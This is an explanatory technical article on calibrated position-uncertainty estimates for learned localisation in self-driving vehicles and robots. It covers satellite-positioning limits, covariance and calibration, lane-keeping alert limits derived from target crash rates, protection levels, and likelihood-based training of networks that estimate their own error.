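# Calibrated uncertainty estimates for learned localisation in robots and self-driving vehicles

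## Position estimates, their errors and what calibration means

Localisation means finding where a robot, car, aircraft or planetary rover is and which way it faces. Many machines now do this with neural networks trained on camera images or laser scans. The result always contains some error, which the machine cannot observe directly while it is moving. A well-designed system therefore also outputs an estimate of how far off the position may be. This estimate is calibrated if it matches the errors that occur. For example, a region meant to contain the true position 95% of the time should do so about 95% of the time.

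A localiser computes a pose, which is position and orientation together. In three dimensions, a pose takes six numbers, three for position and three for rotation. For a car on flat ground, two coordinates and a heading are often enough.

### Why satellite positioning is not enough

A satellite receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals. It normally needs at least four satellites because it has to solve for three coordinates and the offset of its own inexpensive clock. Under open sky, a smartphone is typically within 4.9 m of its true position, according to the US government's page *GPS Accuracy*. Paid correction services are much more accurate. *Vehicular Wireless Positioning* (Saleh, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) cites one that kept horizontal errors in vehicles below 0.5 m 95% of the time.

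Tall buildings break the assumption that the signal travelled in a straight line. Ahmed, Ballal and colleagues (2026), in *GNSS Anomaly Detection in Urban Canyons*, separate two cases. When reflections arrive together with the direct signal, they distort the receiver's timing, and the measured distance can be too long or too short. When a building blocks the direct path and the receiver tracks only a reflection, the detour makes the measured distance too long. Standard corrections exist for satellite clock and orbit errors and for atmospheric delays, but there is no universal correction for reflections because they depend on the walls around the receiver at that moment.

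The resulting errors can be large even in places that look easy. *Improved GNSS Positioning in Urban Environments Using a Logistic Error Model* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with a receiver on a Hong Kong waterfront promenade with open sky on one side. With the conventional calculation and no correction service, the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) was 34.8 m in three dimensions. Sometimes the receiver gives no position at all. *Real-time loosely coupled GNSS and IMU integration via Factor Graph Optimization* (2026) uses a test recording from a dense part of the same city, where satellite positioning was available for 42% of one loop and 39% of the next.

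*Beyond Dead Reckoning* (Saad Saoud, Rakha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated vehicle still needs a continuous position inside a road tunnel, where the satellite signal disappears. On Mars, there are no navigation satellites at all.

One substitute is odometry, which adds up small movements measured from wheel rotation, inertial sensors or successive camera images. Every error stays in the sum, so the estimate drifts. On long drives, the position that NASA's Perseverance rover computes this way can be off by up to 35 m, according to NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026). With that much uncertainty, the rover may end a drive early because it cannot rule out hazardous ground nearby.

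The other substitute is to compare current sensor readings with a stored record of the place. Perseverance has done this since February 2026, matching panoramas to terrain maps made from orbit, which fixes its position to within about 25 cm. On Earth the stored record may be a set of photographs with known poses, a three-dimensional model built from such photographs, or a detailed map made with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. *BEVMAPMATCH* (2026) reviews earlier systems that match against aerial or satellite imagery instead, which saves the cost of a laser survey.

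### The main kinds of learned localiser

A learned localiser uses a trained network either to estimate the pose directly or to produce measurements from which standard geometric methods compute it. The main kinds differ in how much of the computation the network does.

- Direct pose regression: the network takes an image and outputs the pose in one step. A variant, relative pose regression, outputs the displacement and rotation between the new image and a stored image with a known pose.
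- Keypoints with geometry: the network finds recognisable points in the image, such as the corner of a building, and matches them to points with known real-world positions. A perspective-n-point (PnP) calculation then finds the pose from which the camera would see those points where it does.
- Scene coordinates: for each pixel or small patch of the image, the network predicts the three-dimensional location of whatever is visible there. The pose again follows by PnP.
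- Place recognition: the network finds the stored image that most resembles the new one, and the known position of that image serves as the estimate.
- Learned odometry: the network estimates the movement from one image or scan to the next. The result drifts, as in any odometry.
- Learned aids to scan matching: scan matching looks for the shift and rotation that best align two sets of laser points. A network can support the conventional algorithm without replacing it. Dolatabadi, Ayar and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust LiDAR Localization*, trained one to predict how large the alignment error will be before the matching starts.

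*A Guide to Structureless Visual Localization* (Panek, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that store the scene as a database of images, and finds that those with more explicit geometric reasoning generally give more accurate poses. It also cites earlier work in which most methods that regress the pose directly were not much more accurate than taking the pose of the most similar stored image.

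There are also signs when a geometric method fails. A PnP system usually computes many trial poses from small random sets of matches and keeps the one that the most matches agree with. If few matches agree, something is wrong. Zangeneh, Dekel and colleagues (2025) stress in *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Absolute Pose Regression* that direct regression has no such check and produces a pose, however poor, for every input.

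A pose can be wrong even when many matches agree on it. Ferranti, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Pose?*, show an indoor photograph for which 1,247 matches supported the chosen pose, but the position was wrong by 13.6 m. Most of the matches lay on a ceiling with a repeating pattern, so the algorithm had matched one patch of ceiling to another that looked the same. A vehicle needs an estimate of the error in metres and its probability, and a count of matches provides neither.

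### Standard deviation and covariance

The standard deviation, written σ, is the usual way to express such an error and measures the typical size of the errors. If the errors average to zero, σ equals the root-mean-square error. Many systems also model errors with a Gaussian distribution, the bell curve. About 68% of errors then lie within one standard deviation of zero, 95% within two and 99.7% within three.

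A covariance extends this to several quantities at once. Wu and Campbell (2025), in *Semantic and Feature Guided Uncertainty Quantification of Visual Localization for Autonomous Vehicles*, studied a car that locates itself by place recognition. They describe its error with matrices of the form

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} \sigma_x^2 & \rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y \\ \rho\,\sigma_x\sigma_y & \sigma_y^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

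where *x* is the lateral direction, across the lane, and *y* the forward direction. The diagonal holds the squared standard deviations. The correlation ρ, between −1 and 1, expresses how far the two errors rise and fall together. A full six-number pose needs a six-by-six matrix with 21 distinct entries.

A straight tunnel shows why a vehicle needs the off-diagonal terms. The walls run parallel to the direction of travel, so a laser scan determines the distance to each wall but gives almost no information about how far along the tunnel the vehicle is, a problem that *Degeneracy-Orthogonal Geometric Constraints for LiDAR SLAM* (2026) sets out to solve. Suppose the tunnel runs north-east and the standard deviation is 0.05 m across it and 2 m along it. In map coordinates, the east and north errors then each have a standard deviation of 1.41 m. Judging by those two numbers alone, the vehicle could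 easily be in the wrong lane. The correlation of 0.999 between the errors shows that nearly all of the error lies along the road.

### Calibration, overconfidence and sharpness

A single position estimate is not enough to tell whether its predicted uncertainty is right, because an error of 0.25 m is unlikely but possible when the predicted standard deviation is 0.10 m. Calibration describes how well predicted uncertainties match the actual errors over many estimates. A localiser is overconfident if it predicts smaller errors than those that occur, and underconfident if it predicts larger ones.

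Slight overconfidence can make a localisation system greatly underestimate how often its error will exceed a safety limit. For example, a car might report a lateral standard deviation of 0.10 m when its lateral error must stay within 0.30 m, a maximum called the alert limit. If the errors are Gaussian with zero mean and the reported value is correct, the limit is three standard deviations from zero and the error exceeds it 0.27% of the time. If the true standard deviation is 0.15 m, the limit is only two standard deviations from zero and the error exceeds it 4.6% of the time, about seventeen times as often.

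| True standard deviation | Errors beyond 0.30 m | Relative to the reported 0.10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.27% | 1 |
| 0.12 m | 1.2% | 4.6 times |
| 0.15 m | 4.6% | 17 times |
| 0.20 m | 13.4% | 49 times |

Average accuracy shows little of this. The mean size of the error grows only from 8 cm to 12 cm between the 0.10 m and 0.15 m cases. Saad Saoud and colleagues list an overconfident learned component among the failures that accuracy figures can miss, because the mean error stays acceptable while large errors exceed the declared bound too often. They judge that an estimate with a larger error and a correct bound may be more useful than one with a smaller average error that occasionally jumps into the next lane without warning.

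Underconfidence causes problems too. If the same car reported a standard deviation of 0.15 m when the true value was 0.10 m, it would plan for a 4.6% chance of exceeding the limit when the real chance was 0.27%. It might then slow down or hand over control unnecessarily.

The percentages also assume that errors follow a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. Real errors often have heavier tails, so very large errors are more common than a Gaussian predicts. Li and colleagues found this in the satellite distance measurements used to compute their Hong Kong positions, and chose the logistic distribution as a practical replacement. If the car's lateral errors followed a logistic distribution with a standard deviation of exactly 0.10 m, they would exceed 0.30 m about 0.86% of the time, three times the Gaussian figure. A Gaussian calculation would therefore understate the risk even though the reported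 standard deviation was correct. Wu and Campbell found that the place-recognition car's errors were not Gaussian in poor weather and light.

Calibration alone does not make a stated error useful. A localiser whose lateral error has a standard deviation of 1 m everywhere, and which always reports 1 m, is perfectly calibrated. But its error exceeds 0.30 m about 76% of the time, so the car can never rely on the position to stay in its lane.

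A constant error estimate can also be right on average but wrong in each weather condition. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 m in clear weather, which makes up 90% of the driving, and 0.30 m in snow. A localiser that always reports "within 0.20 m" is correct about 95% of the time overall, so it would pass a test for 95% coverage that pools all the driving. In clear weather it is almost always correct, and a range half as wide would be enough for 95%. In snow it is correct only about half the time.

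The constant report lacks sharpness where conditions are good. Sharpness is how narrow the stated uncertainty is, whether or not it is correct. It is useful only with calibration, since any localiser can look sharp by reporting tiny errors. The aim is the narrowest range that is still correct, which must change with the conditions. Wu and Campbell therefore predict a separate error distribution for each image. An earlier method used one error model for a whole drive, which could not account for a lorry blocking the view in a single frame.

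### Noise in the data and ignorance in the model

Position errors from a network have two sources, which respond differently to more training. One is noise or ambiguity in the data, called aleatoric uncertainty. Blur and darkness remove information from an image. Two identical staircases produce nearly the same image from two different places, as Zangeneh and colleagues note, and no amount of training data will let a network tell them apart from that image alone. A single covariance describes this case badly, because the camera could be in either place and the centre of the covariance ellipse may fall in a wall between them.

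The other source is epistemic uncertainty, which arises when the training data is not enough to determine the right output for a given input. Adding relevant training data reduces it.

Epistemic uncertainty grows under distribution shift, when the conditions of use differ from those of training or calibration. Training fits the network's outputs to the examples, which constrains them closely for similar inputs. For inputs far from the examples, many networks that fit the training data equally well would give different poses, and nothing in the data favours the correct one. An error estimate from a network trained on the same examples can fail in the same way.

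Zangeneh and colleagues measured both effects by training direct pose regressors on one sequence of camera images from a university campus and testing them on another, which followed a partly different route in different light. The median position error was between 23 m and 30 m for the four methods compared, against 0.7 m to 1.3 m on a standard outdoor benchmark. Each method also estimated its own uncertainty. In the best of them, this estimate rose with the error while errors were small, but beyond a certain point it stopped rising even as the errors kept growing. They suggest this is probably because a model cannot distinguish one unfamiliar scene from another when the images are far enough from its training data.

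## How much position error a vehicle can tolerate

The alert limit is the largest position error at which an operation is still safe. For a self-driving car, the operation is usually staying in its lane, so the limit depends on the space between the car and the lane edges. Reid, Houts and colleagues at Ford derived limits from US road standards in *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). A survey by Saleh and colleagues still gives these limits as the requirement for vehicle automation.

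### The box around the vehicle

A US freeway lane is 3.6 m wide and the largest passenger vehicle is 2.1 m wide, so on a straight road the vehicle has 0.75 m on each side when it drives in the middle of the lane. If the lateral error is larger than that, the vehicle could cross the line while its own estimate still places it in the lane.

On a bend the car is straight and the lane is curved. Reid and colleagues draw a rectangle around the car, which extends beyond it by the lateral limit on each side and by the longitudinal limit at each end. The largest rectangle that fits in the bend touches the inner lane edge at the middle of its inner side, and the outer lane edge at its two outer corners. In a lane of width *w* whose centreline has radius *r*, the inner edge has radius $r_{\text{in}}=r-w/2$ and the outer edge $r_{\text{out}}=r+w/2$. Pythagoras's theorem links the rectangle's width *x*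 to its length *y*:

$$(r_{\text{in}}+x)^2+\frac{y^2}{4}=r_{\text{out}}^2$$

Solving for the width gives

$$x=\sqrt{r_{\text{out}}^2-\frac{y^2}{4}}-r_{\text{in}}$$

The limits are what remains after subtracting the vehicle's width $w_v$ and length $l_v$:

$$\text{lateral limit}=\frac{x-w_v}{2},\qquad \text{longitudinal limit}=\frac{y-l_v}{2}$$

On a bend, the corners of a longer rectangle reach further towards the outer edge, so the rectangle must be narrower to fit. Allowing more error along the road therefore leaves less room for error across it. The size of this effect depends on the bend. For a vehicle 5.8 m long, raising the longitudinal limit from 0.33 m to 1.50 m lowers the lateral limit by only 1 cm on a freeway interchange with a radius of 150 m. On a street 3 m wide with a radius of 20 m, the same change lowers the lateral limit from 0.33 m to 0.22 m.

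The rectangle is cautious because its corners represent the largest lateral and longitudinal errors occurring together. Kigotho and Rife used an ellipse, which excludes those combinations, in *Comparison of Rectangular and Elliptical Alert Limits for Lane-Keeping Applications*. On the same 3 m street, with the lateral limit fixed at 0.30 m, the largest passenger vehicle could tolerate a longitudinal error of 1.65 m instead of 0.68 m. When the two limits are equal, the ellipse gains only about 5%. The long, narrow shape suits cameras and lidar, which usually measure the distance to lane lines and kerbs better than the distance travelled along them.

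### Limits by road and vehicle

Freeway bends are so gentle that they hardly restrict the longitudinal limit. Reid and colleagues set it at 1.50 m, less than half the length of a small car, so that a vehicle can find exit ramps and share its position with others. With that setting, the lateral limit for the largest passenger vehicle is 0.72 m. On local streets, a car making a right-angle turn needs equal accuracy in both directions, so they set the two limits equal, at 0.33 m for the same vehicle.

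| Vehicle | Local street, lateral and longitudinal | Freeway, lateral | Freeway, longitudinal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-size car | 0.48 m | 0.85 m | 1.50 m |
| Full-size car | 0.42 m | 0.80 m | 1.50 m |
| Standard pickup | 0.38 m | 0.76 m | 1.50 m |
| Largest passenger vehicle | 0.33 m | 0.72 m | 1.50 m |
| Six-wheel pickup | none given | 0.56 m | 1.50 m |

The vertical limit is 1.47 m everywhere, a third of the minimum clearance between road decks, so that the car can determine which level of an interchange it is on.

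The limits in the table must also cover errors in orientation. If the estimated heading is wrong, the rectangle turns and its corners swing outwards. A rule of thumb for the lateral direction is

$$\delta_{\text{lat}}+l_v\,\delta_{\text{angle}}<\text{lateral limit}$$

where $\delta_{\text{lat}}$ is the lateral position error and $\delta_{\text{angle}}$ the orientation error in radians. An orientation error of 1.5° on a vehicle 5.8 m long uses up 0.15 m, which leaves 0.57 m of the freeway limit for position. On local streets the allowance is 0.5°, which leaves 0.29 m. For a mid-size car on a freeway, the limit after this deduction is 0.72 m, the figure that Saleh and colleagues quote. It happens to equal the limit for the largest vehicle before the deduction.

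Other forms of transport can tolerate much larger position errors. Reid and colleagues list a vertical alert limit of 5 m for fully automatic aircraft landing, and an alert limit of 2.5 m for telling which of two parallel tracks a train is on.

### From an accident rate to a standard deviation

An alert limit also needs an integrity risk, which is the probability that the error exceeds the limit without a warning. *Integrity and Credibility in Navigation* (Yan, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines this risk over a stated period of operation and includes a time-to-alert, the longest permitted delay between the error passing the limit and an effective warning. For locating vulnerable road users such as pedestrians, one requirement in Saleh and colleagues' survey combines an alert limit of 0.4 m with a time-to-alert of one second.

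Reid and colleagues work backwards from a target accident rate:

1. The target is 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal crashes per mile, roughly the record of US commercial aviation between 2010 and 2015. US roads in 2016 had about fifty times as many.
2. They assume that one failure in a hundred causes a fatal crash, which permits 2 × 10⁻⁸ failures per mile.
3. Half of these go to the vehicle's hardware and half to the self-driving system, so each may fail 10⁻⁸ times per mile.
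4. Localisation receives a tenth of the self-driving share, 10⁻⁹ per mile, because its errors carry over into planning and control.
5. At speeds of 10 to 85 miles per hour, this becomes about 10⁻⁸ per hour, taking the strict end of the range.

The ratio in the second step is uncertain because it comes from crashes reported to the police, and many minor ones go unreported. Reid and colleagues expect it to be accurate to within a factor of ten for most driving.

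If the errors are Gaussian with zero mean, one in 10⁸ falls more than 5.73 standard deviations from zero. Dividing the 0.57 m freeway limit by 5.73 gives a required standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the figure for local streets is 0.05 m. This means the position estimate must be within 0.20 m of the true position 95% of the time on freeways, and within 0.10 m on local streets.

This conversion treats a rate per hour as if it were a share of individual positions. Yan and colleagues note that the risk at one moment and the risk over a whole operation need matching definitions, and that the link between them depends on how errors persist over time. If an error typically lasts ten seconds, an hour contains about 360 separate chances to exceed the limit. The limit then has to be roughly 6.7 standard deviations from zero, which tightens the freeway requirement from 0.10 m to about 0.085 m.

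### When a driver shares the task

In *Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), Reid, Neish and Manning extended the method to driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person supervises. All three are founders of Xona Space Systems, a satellite-navigation company.

The model assumes that the assistance system is no better than human drivers, who cause about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ failures per mile, and that the supervising driver misses 40% of the system's failures. This is slightly more than the 37% in a study of drivers taking over control, while the equivalent calculation for a partly automated aircraft approach assumes that the pilot misses 25%. Together, system and driver would have about 4 × 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per mile, 2.5 times fewer than drivers have today. The model again allots localisation a tenth of the system's failures, or about 10⁻⁶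 per hour at 10 miles per hour.

That is a hundred times the risk allowed for full self-driving, but it makes little difference to the accuracy required. The limit is now 4.89 standard deviations instead of 5.73, so the standard deviation can be only 17% larger. An easier task makes a much bigger difference, since a system that only has to identify which lane the car is in can tolerate more than twice the error of one that keeps the car within the lane.

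| Task | Freeway, lateral limit | Local street, lateral limit |
|---|---|---|
| Which road (two lanes wide) | 2.26 m | 1.93 m |
| Which lane | 1.11 m | 0.89 m |
| Keeping within the lane | 0.41 m | 0.21 m |

The 0.41 m limit for lane keeping is tighter than the 0.57 m limit for a fully self-driving car because the 2022 figures exclude the part of the allowed error reserved for the map. With that part included, the lane-keeping limit would be 0.58 m.

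The predicted crash rate depends heavily on the assumption that drivers catch 60% of failures. If they caught none, it would rise almost to the present level. The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that UN delegates approved a wider range of assisted-driving features in January. A further proposal from April, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026), would let systems operate without prompting drivers to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h. It is unclear whether drivers would still catch 60% of failures under such rules. No revised position limits seem to have accompanied these changes.

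### Protection levels and the Stanford diagram

A moving car cannot observe its true position error, so it computes a protection level, an upper bound on the error that should hold with the required probability. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system declares the position unavailable. Availability is the share of time the position is usable.

The Stanford diagram is used to check this arrangement afterwards, when the true errors are known from a more accurate reference. The horizontal axis shows the true error and the vertical axis shows the protection level, with the alert limit marked on both. *The Stanford – ESA Integrity Diagram* (Tossaint, Samson and colleagues, 2006) describes the outcomes. The examples below use the 0.57 m freeway limit.

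| True error | Protection level | Outcome | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 m | 0.40 m | Normal operation | The car uses a good position |
| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | Misleading information | The bound is wrong, but the error is within the alert limit |
| 0.70 m | 0.40 m | Hazardously misleading information | The car may leave its lane without warning |
| 0.10 m or 0.70 m | 0.80 m | Unavailable | The car must not rely on the position |

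Definitions of "hazardously misleading information" vary, so a count of hazardous events should be reported with the definition used. The National Academies, in an account of US aviation work, apply the term to any error above the protection level, whether or not it exceeds the alert limit. *Incremental-Smoothing-Based ARAIM Protection Levels* (2026) notes that a protection level above the alert limit can still be a valid bound on the error, even though the position is unavailable for the operation.

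The unavailable case includes false alarms, which reduce availability because the car slows down or hands over control even though its true position error was small enough. When an alarm is missed, the car is less safe because it keeps using a position whose error exceeds the limit.

Calibration determines how often each happens. Suppose a car's lateral standard deviation is 0.08 m in clear weather, which makes up 90% of its driving, and 0.15 m in rain. If it reports both correctly and sets the protection level at 5.73 standard deviations, the protection level is 0.46 m in clear weather and 0.86 m in rain. Only the first is within the 0.57 m limit, so the position is available 90% of the time. In rain, only about one position in 7,000 is wrong by more than 0.57 m, so nearly every alarm is false. The alarms are still justified, because that risk is 14,000 times the permitted 10⁻⁸. If the car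 reported 0.08 m in rain as well, the alarms would stop and it would keep driving with the excessive risk. If it reported 0.15 m in clear weather as well, its position would never be available.

*Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization* (2021) plots 15,000 protection levels from a learned, camera-based localiser against the alert limits for a mid-size car. When the calculation left out epistemic uncertainty, the true error exceeded the protection level in 5% of cases laterally and longitudinally, and in 3% vertically. Including it reduced all three rates to 1% or less. In a large share of the failures, the protection level was above the alert limit, so the system had correctly flagged the position as unsafe. Even so, a failure rate near 1% is far too high for a target of 10⁻⁸ per hour.

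A diagram with no points in the hazardous region can also make a system look safer than it is. Tossaint and colleagues found a day on which a test version of Europe's satellite-correction system produced no misleading information when the receiver used every satellite in view. When they recomputed the position from every possible subset of four or more satellites, many subsets gave errors above their protection levels, which showed that good measurements had masked the effect of bad ones in the full set.

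### How much margin the assumptions use up

The 2019 derivation assumes a perfect map, perfect control of the car and Gaussian errors. None of these holds exactly.

**The map.** Reid and colleagues measure position relative to the map, so an error in the map adds to the car's own. For independent errors, the squared standard deviations add up:

$$\sigma_{\text{total}}^2=\sigma_{\text{localisation}}^2+\sigma_{\text{map}}^2$$

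If the map and the localiser receive equal shares of the allowed error, as in the 2022 requirements, each limit is the total divided by √2. This lowers the localiser's limit by 29%, from 0.57 m to 0.40 m. A constant offset is worse than a random error of the same size. If the map shows a lane line 0.10 m from its true position along a whole stretch of road, the limit on one side falls by the full 0.10 m.

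**Control.** No car follows its intended path exactly, so Kigotho and Rife subtract the largest tracking error from the lateral limit. They describe zero tracking error as the most optimistic case. If the car can stray 0.10 m from its path, the freeway limit falls by 18%, from 0.57 m to 0.47 m. On a local street, the same 0.10 m is about a third of the 0.29 m available. The choice of path also affects the margin. On the 3 m street with a 20 m radius, the rectangle fits only if the car drives about 12 cm inside the centreline. If it follows the centreline, the margin on the outside of the bend drops from 0.33 m to 0.21 m, before any allowance for heading.

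Position errors also affect the steering. Kigotho, Rife and Wassaf, in *Lane-Keeping Safety and Time Correlation of Navigation Errors*, simulated 1,000 drives around a bend with a 10 m radius, with measurement errors that persisted for about ten seconds. Longitudinal errors nearly doubled the lateral errors on the bend, because a car that misjudges how far along the road it is turns too early or too late. The simulated longitudinal errors had a standard deviation of 1.5 m, far more than the local-street limits permit, so the same doubling can't be assumed for a car that meets those limits. Heading errors mostly shrank, because the controller corrected the sideways drift they caused. With a 2° standard deviation in the heading sensor, the standard deviation of the car's actual heading was only 0.45° on the straight, but it reached 6.45° at the start of the bend.

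The factor of 5.73 assumes that errors remain Gaussian far beyond the range that ordinary tests cover, and Reid and colleagues acknowledge that real errors may not. With the logistic distribution, the heavier-tailed alternative that fitted satellite errors in Hong Kong, the limit would have to be 10.5 standard deviations from zero. The standard deviation required on a freeway would then fall from 0.10 m to 0.054 m. With a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the error would exceed the limit about 6,000 times as often as intended. A common remedy is to use a wider Gaussian that covers the heavy tail, but Yan and colleagues note that this raises protection levels and reduces availability.

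The table applies each correction to the freeway requirement for the largest passenger vehicle. The tracking error of 0.10 m is an illustrative value.

| Assumption changed | Lateral limit for localisation | Required standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 m | 0.10 m |
| Map receives an equal share | 0.40 m | 0.070 m |
| Car strays up to 0.10 m from its path | 0.47 m | 0.082 m |
| Errors follow a logistic distribution | 0.57 m | 0.054 m |
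| All three | 0.33 m | 0.032 m |

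## How learned localisers estimate their own error

A network that estimates a position can also output a covariance for it. Training data includes the true position for each image but not the covariance, since each image produces only one error. Most systems therefore train on a loss that is lowest when the predicted covariance matches the spread of errors over many similar images. Others compare the outputs of several networks, or repeat the same measurement many times and measure how much the results vary. Keypoint systems estimate the error in each keypoint's image position and compute the pose covariance from these estimates.

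### The likelihood loss

In one dimension, the network outputs a mean μ, which serves as the position estimate, and a variance σ², the square of the standard deviation. Together they define a Gaussian. Training adjusts the network until these Gaussians give high probability to the true positions *y*. The quantity to minimise is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which is, apart from a constant,

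$$\ell=\tfrac12\log\sigma^2+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

The second term shrinks as σ² grows, so on its own it would drive the stated error towards infinity. The first term grows with σ² and prevents that. Their balance point follows from the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial\ell}{\partial\sigma^2}=\frac{\sigma^2-(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}$$

For a single image, the derivative is zero when the variance σ² equals the squared error. But the network's only input is the image, so it must give the same variance to all images it cannot distinguish. Averaged over those images, the derivative is zero when σ² equals the mean squared error.

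The loss increases much more when the predicted error is too small than when it is too large by the same factor. If the root-mean-square error is 0.30 m, predicting 0.10 m puts the average loss 2.90 above its minimum, while predicting 0.90 m puts it 0.65 above.

For several quantities at once, a covariance Σ replaces the variance:

$$\ell=\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma+\tfrac12(y-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(y-\mu)$$

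The determinant, det Σ, grows with the volume of the uncertainty region. The second term contains the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the error in standard deviations and accounts for correlations. The loss is again lowest when Σ equals the average of $(y-\mu)(y-\mu)^\top$ over the observed errors.

### Keeping the covariance valid

A covariance matrix must give a positive variance in every direction, but a network that outputs the matrix entries freely can break this rule. Suppose it outputs variances of 1 m² for the east and north errors and a covariance of 2 m² between them. The difference between the two errors would have a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 2 = −2 m². The determinant would be −3 m⁴, and the loss would be undefined because it includes the logarithm of the determinant.

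The standard remedy is the Cholesky form. The network outputs the entries of a triangular matrix *L*, and the covariance is *L* multiplied by its own transpose. In two dimensions:

$$L=\begin{pmatrix}a&0\\b&c\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=LL^\top=\begin{pmatrix}a^2&ab\\ab&b^2+c^2\end{pmatrix}$$

Any value of *b* gives a valid covariance as long as *a* and *c* are positive. The network keeps them positive by passing its raw output *v* for each diagonal entry through a function such as softplus, $\log(1+e^v)$, which is always above zero. Using *L* also simplifies the loss, because log det Σ is twice the sum of the logarithms of the diagonal entries of *L*. The network needs six outputs to represent the covariance of three coordinates and 21 for a full pose.

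### How joint training can harm the position estimate

The loss is lowest at the correct mean and variance, but training may never reach that point. In *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) trained a network to fit a sine wave with very little noise. After ten million updates, the network still fitted part of the wave badly and predicted a large variance there. With an ordinary squared-error loss, it reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates.

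The cause is the derivative of the loss with respect to the mean, (μ − *y*)/σ², which sets how strongly each example corrects the estimate. Suppose one image has an error of 1 m and a predicted standard deviation of 1 m, and another has 0.1 m for both. Under squared error, the first image corrects the network ten times as strongly as the second. Dividing by the variance gives it only a tenth of the second's influence. Images that the network fits well early on therefore dominate the rest of training, and the others fall further behind.

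Neglecting images is useful if they are too foggy to reveal a position, but harmful if they are merely difficult. In a simulated task with sliding objects, Seitzer and colleagues found that the neglected examples were the most important ones to model correctly.

One remedy multiplies each example's loss by σ^(2β), the predicted variance raised to the power β, which training treats as a constant weight. Setting β to 0 leaves the loss unchanged, and setting it to 1 corrects the mean exactly as squared error would. Setting it to 0.5 generally gave the best compromise between accuracy and likelihood. Another approach is to let squared error alone shape the network's internal features, but *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2026) warns that such features may be a poor basis for predicting the variance. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes checking that the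 mean squared error is no worse than that of a comparable network trained to output only the mean.

Another problem arises when a network is large enough to reproduce every training position exactly. The training error is then zero, so the best variance is also zero and the loss has no finite minimum. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes the loss as completely unstable in this case.

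### Errors in orientation

Angles wrap around, so ordinary subtraction can give the wrong error. An estimated heading of 359° is 2° away from a true heading of 1°, but subtraction gives 358°. In three dimensions, many systems store orientation as a unit quaternion, four numbers whose squares add up to one. Changing one of them means changing at least one other, so their errors cannot be independent.

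The usual solution is to express the error as the small movement that would take the estimated pose to the true one. Zangeneh and colleagues write the true pose *T* as

$$T=\hat T\exp(\xi^\wedge)$$

where $\hat T$ is the estimate and ξ contains six numbers, three for a shift and three for a rotation. The rotation part is a vector along the axis of rotation, and its length is the angle in radians. The exponential turns the six numbers into a change of pose. For errors of a few degrees, these numbers behave almost like ordinary distances, and a Gaussian with a six-by-six covariance describes them well. If the standard deviation is 90° or more, much of the Gaussian lies beyond half a turn, where a larger number means a smaller rotation in the opposite direction.

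The errors refer to the vehicle's own forward, sideways and vertical directions when the correction is multiplied on the right, as above, and to the map's axes when it is multiplied on the left. Software that confuses the two conventions could treat a large error along the road as an error across it.

### Places that look alike

A single Gaussian describes the position badly when two places look the same. If two identical staircases are 20 m apart and half of the training images come from each, the likelihood loss is lowest when the mean is halfway between them and the standard deviation is 10 m.

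When an image could have been taken at any of several staircases, a mixture model gives each staircase its own peak in the predicted distribution. The network outputs several Gaussians whose weights add up to one. Zangeneh and colleagues avoid choosing the number of peaks in advance. Their network takes the image and two random numbers and outputs one pose. Running it repeatedly with new random numbers produces clusters of poses, one at each place the camera could be.

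In scenes with repeated structures, the method's median position error was 0.21 m, against 0.87 m to 1.36 m for three other methods. But for every method that produces several poses per image, these figures include only the 10% of poses closest to the truth. The result therefore shows that the right place was among the candidates, though a vehicle would need other information to choose it.

Laser scans have the same problem. In *CELLO-3D* (2018), repeatedly matching a scan taken among regularly spaced pillars gave three separate clusters of poses.

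### CoordiNet: uncertainty for direct pose regression

In *CoordiNet*, Moreau, Piasco and colleagues (2021) applied joint training to cars. Their network takes one camera image and outputs the pose and its uncertainty through two branches. The uncertainty has four numbers, one for each position coordinate and one for rotation as a whole. They also tried learning the correlations, but this made the poses less accurate.

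For each of the four components, the loss is

$$\ell_i=L_i\,e^{-s_i}+s_i$$

where $L_i$ is the absolute position error, or the angle between the estimated and true orientations, and $s_i$ is the network's output. Moreau and colleagues treat $e^{s_i}$ as a variance. But the loss is lowest when $e^{s_i}$ equals the mean absolute error. It corresponds to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian, and whose standard deviation is √2 times the mean absolute error. Treating the output as a variance overstates small errors and understates large ones:

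| Mean absolute error | Standard deviation if the output is used as a variance | Standard deviation of the matching Laplace distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 0.55 m | 0.42 m |
| 4 m | 2.0 m | 5.7 m |

Moreau and colleagues found that the network's error estimates were often too low, and they attribute this to overfitting. Late in training, the network makes smaller errors on its training images than on new ones, and the uncertainty branch learns from those smaller errors. They therefore retrained only the uncertainty layer, using images held back from the main training.

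They then passed the poses and stated errors to a Kalman filter, an algorithm that combines successive measurements, for one drive in Paris:

| Method | Median error | Mean error | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 0.99 m | 2.97 m | 510 m |
| Filter with one fixed covariance | 0.97 m | 3.27 m | 423 m |
| Filter with learned uncertainty | 0.95 m | 2.07 m | 72 m |
| Filter with retrained uncertainty | 1.00 m | 1.95 m | 32 m |

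The learned uncertainty barely changed the median error. It helped in the rare failures, where a large predicted error made the filter give less weight to a bad pose.

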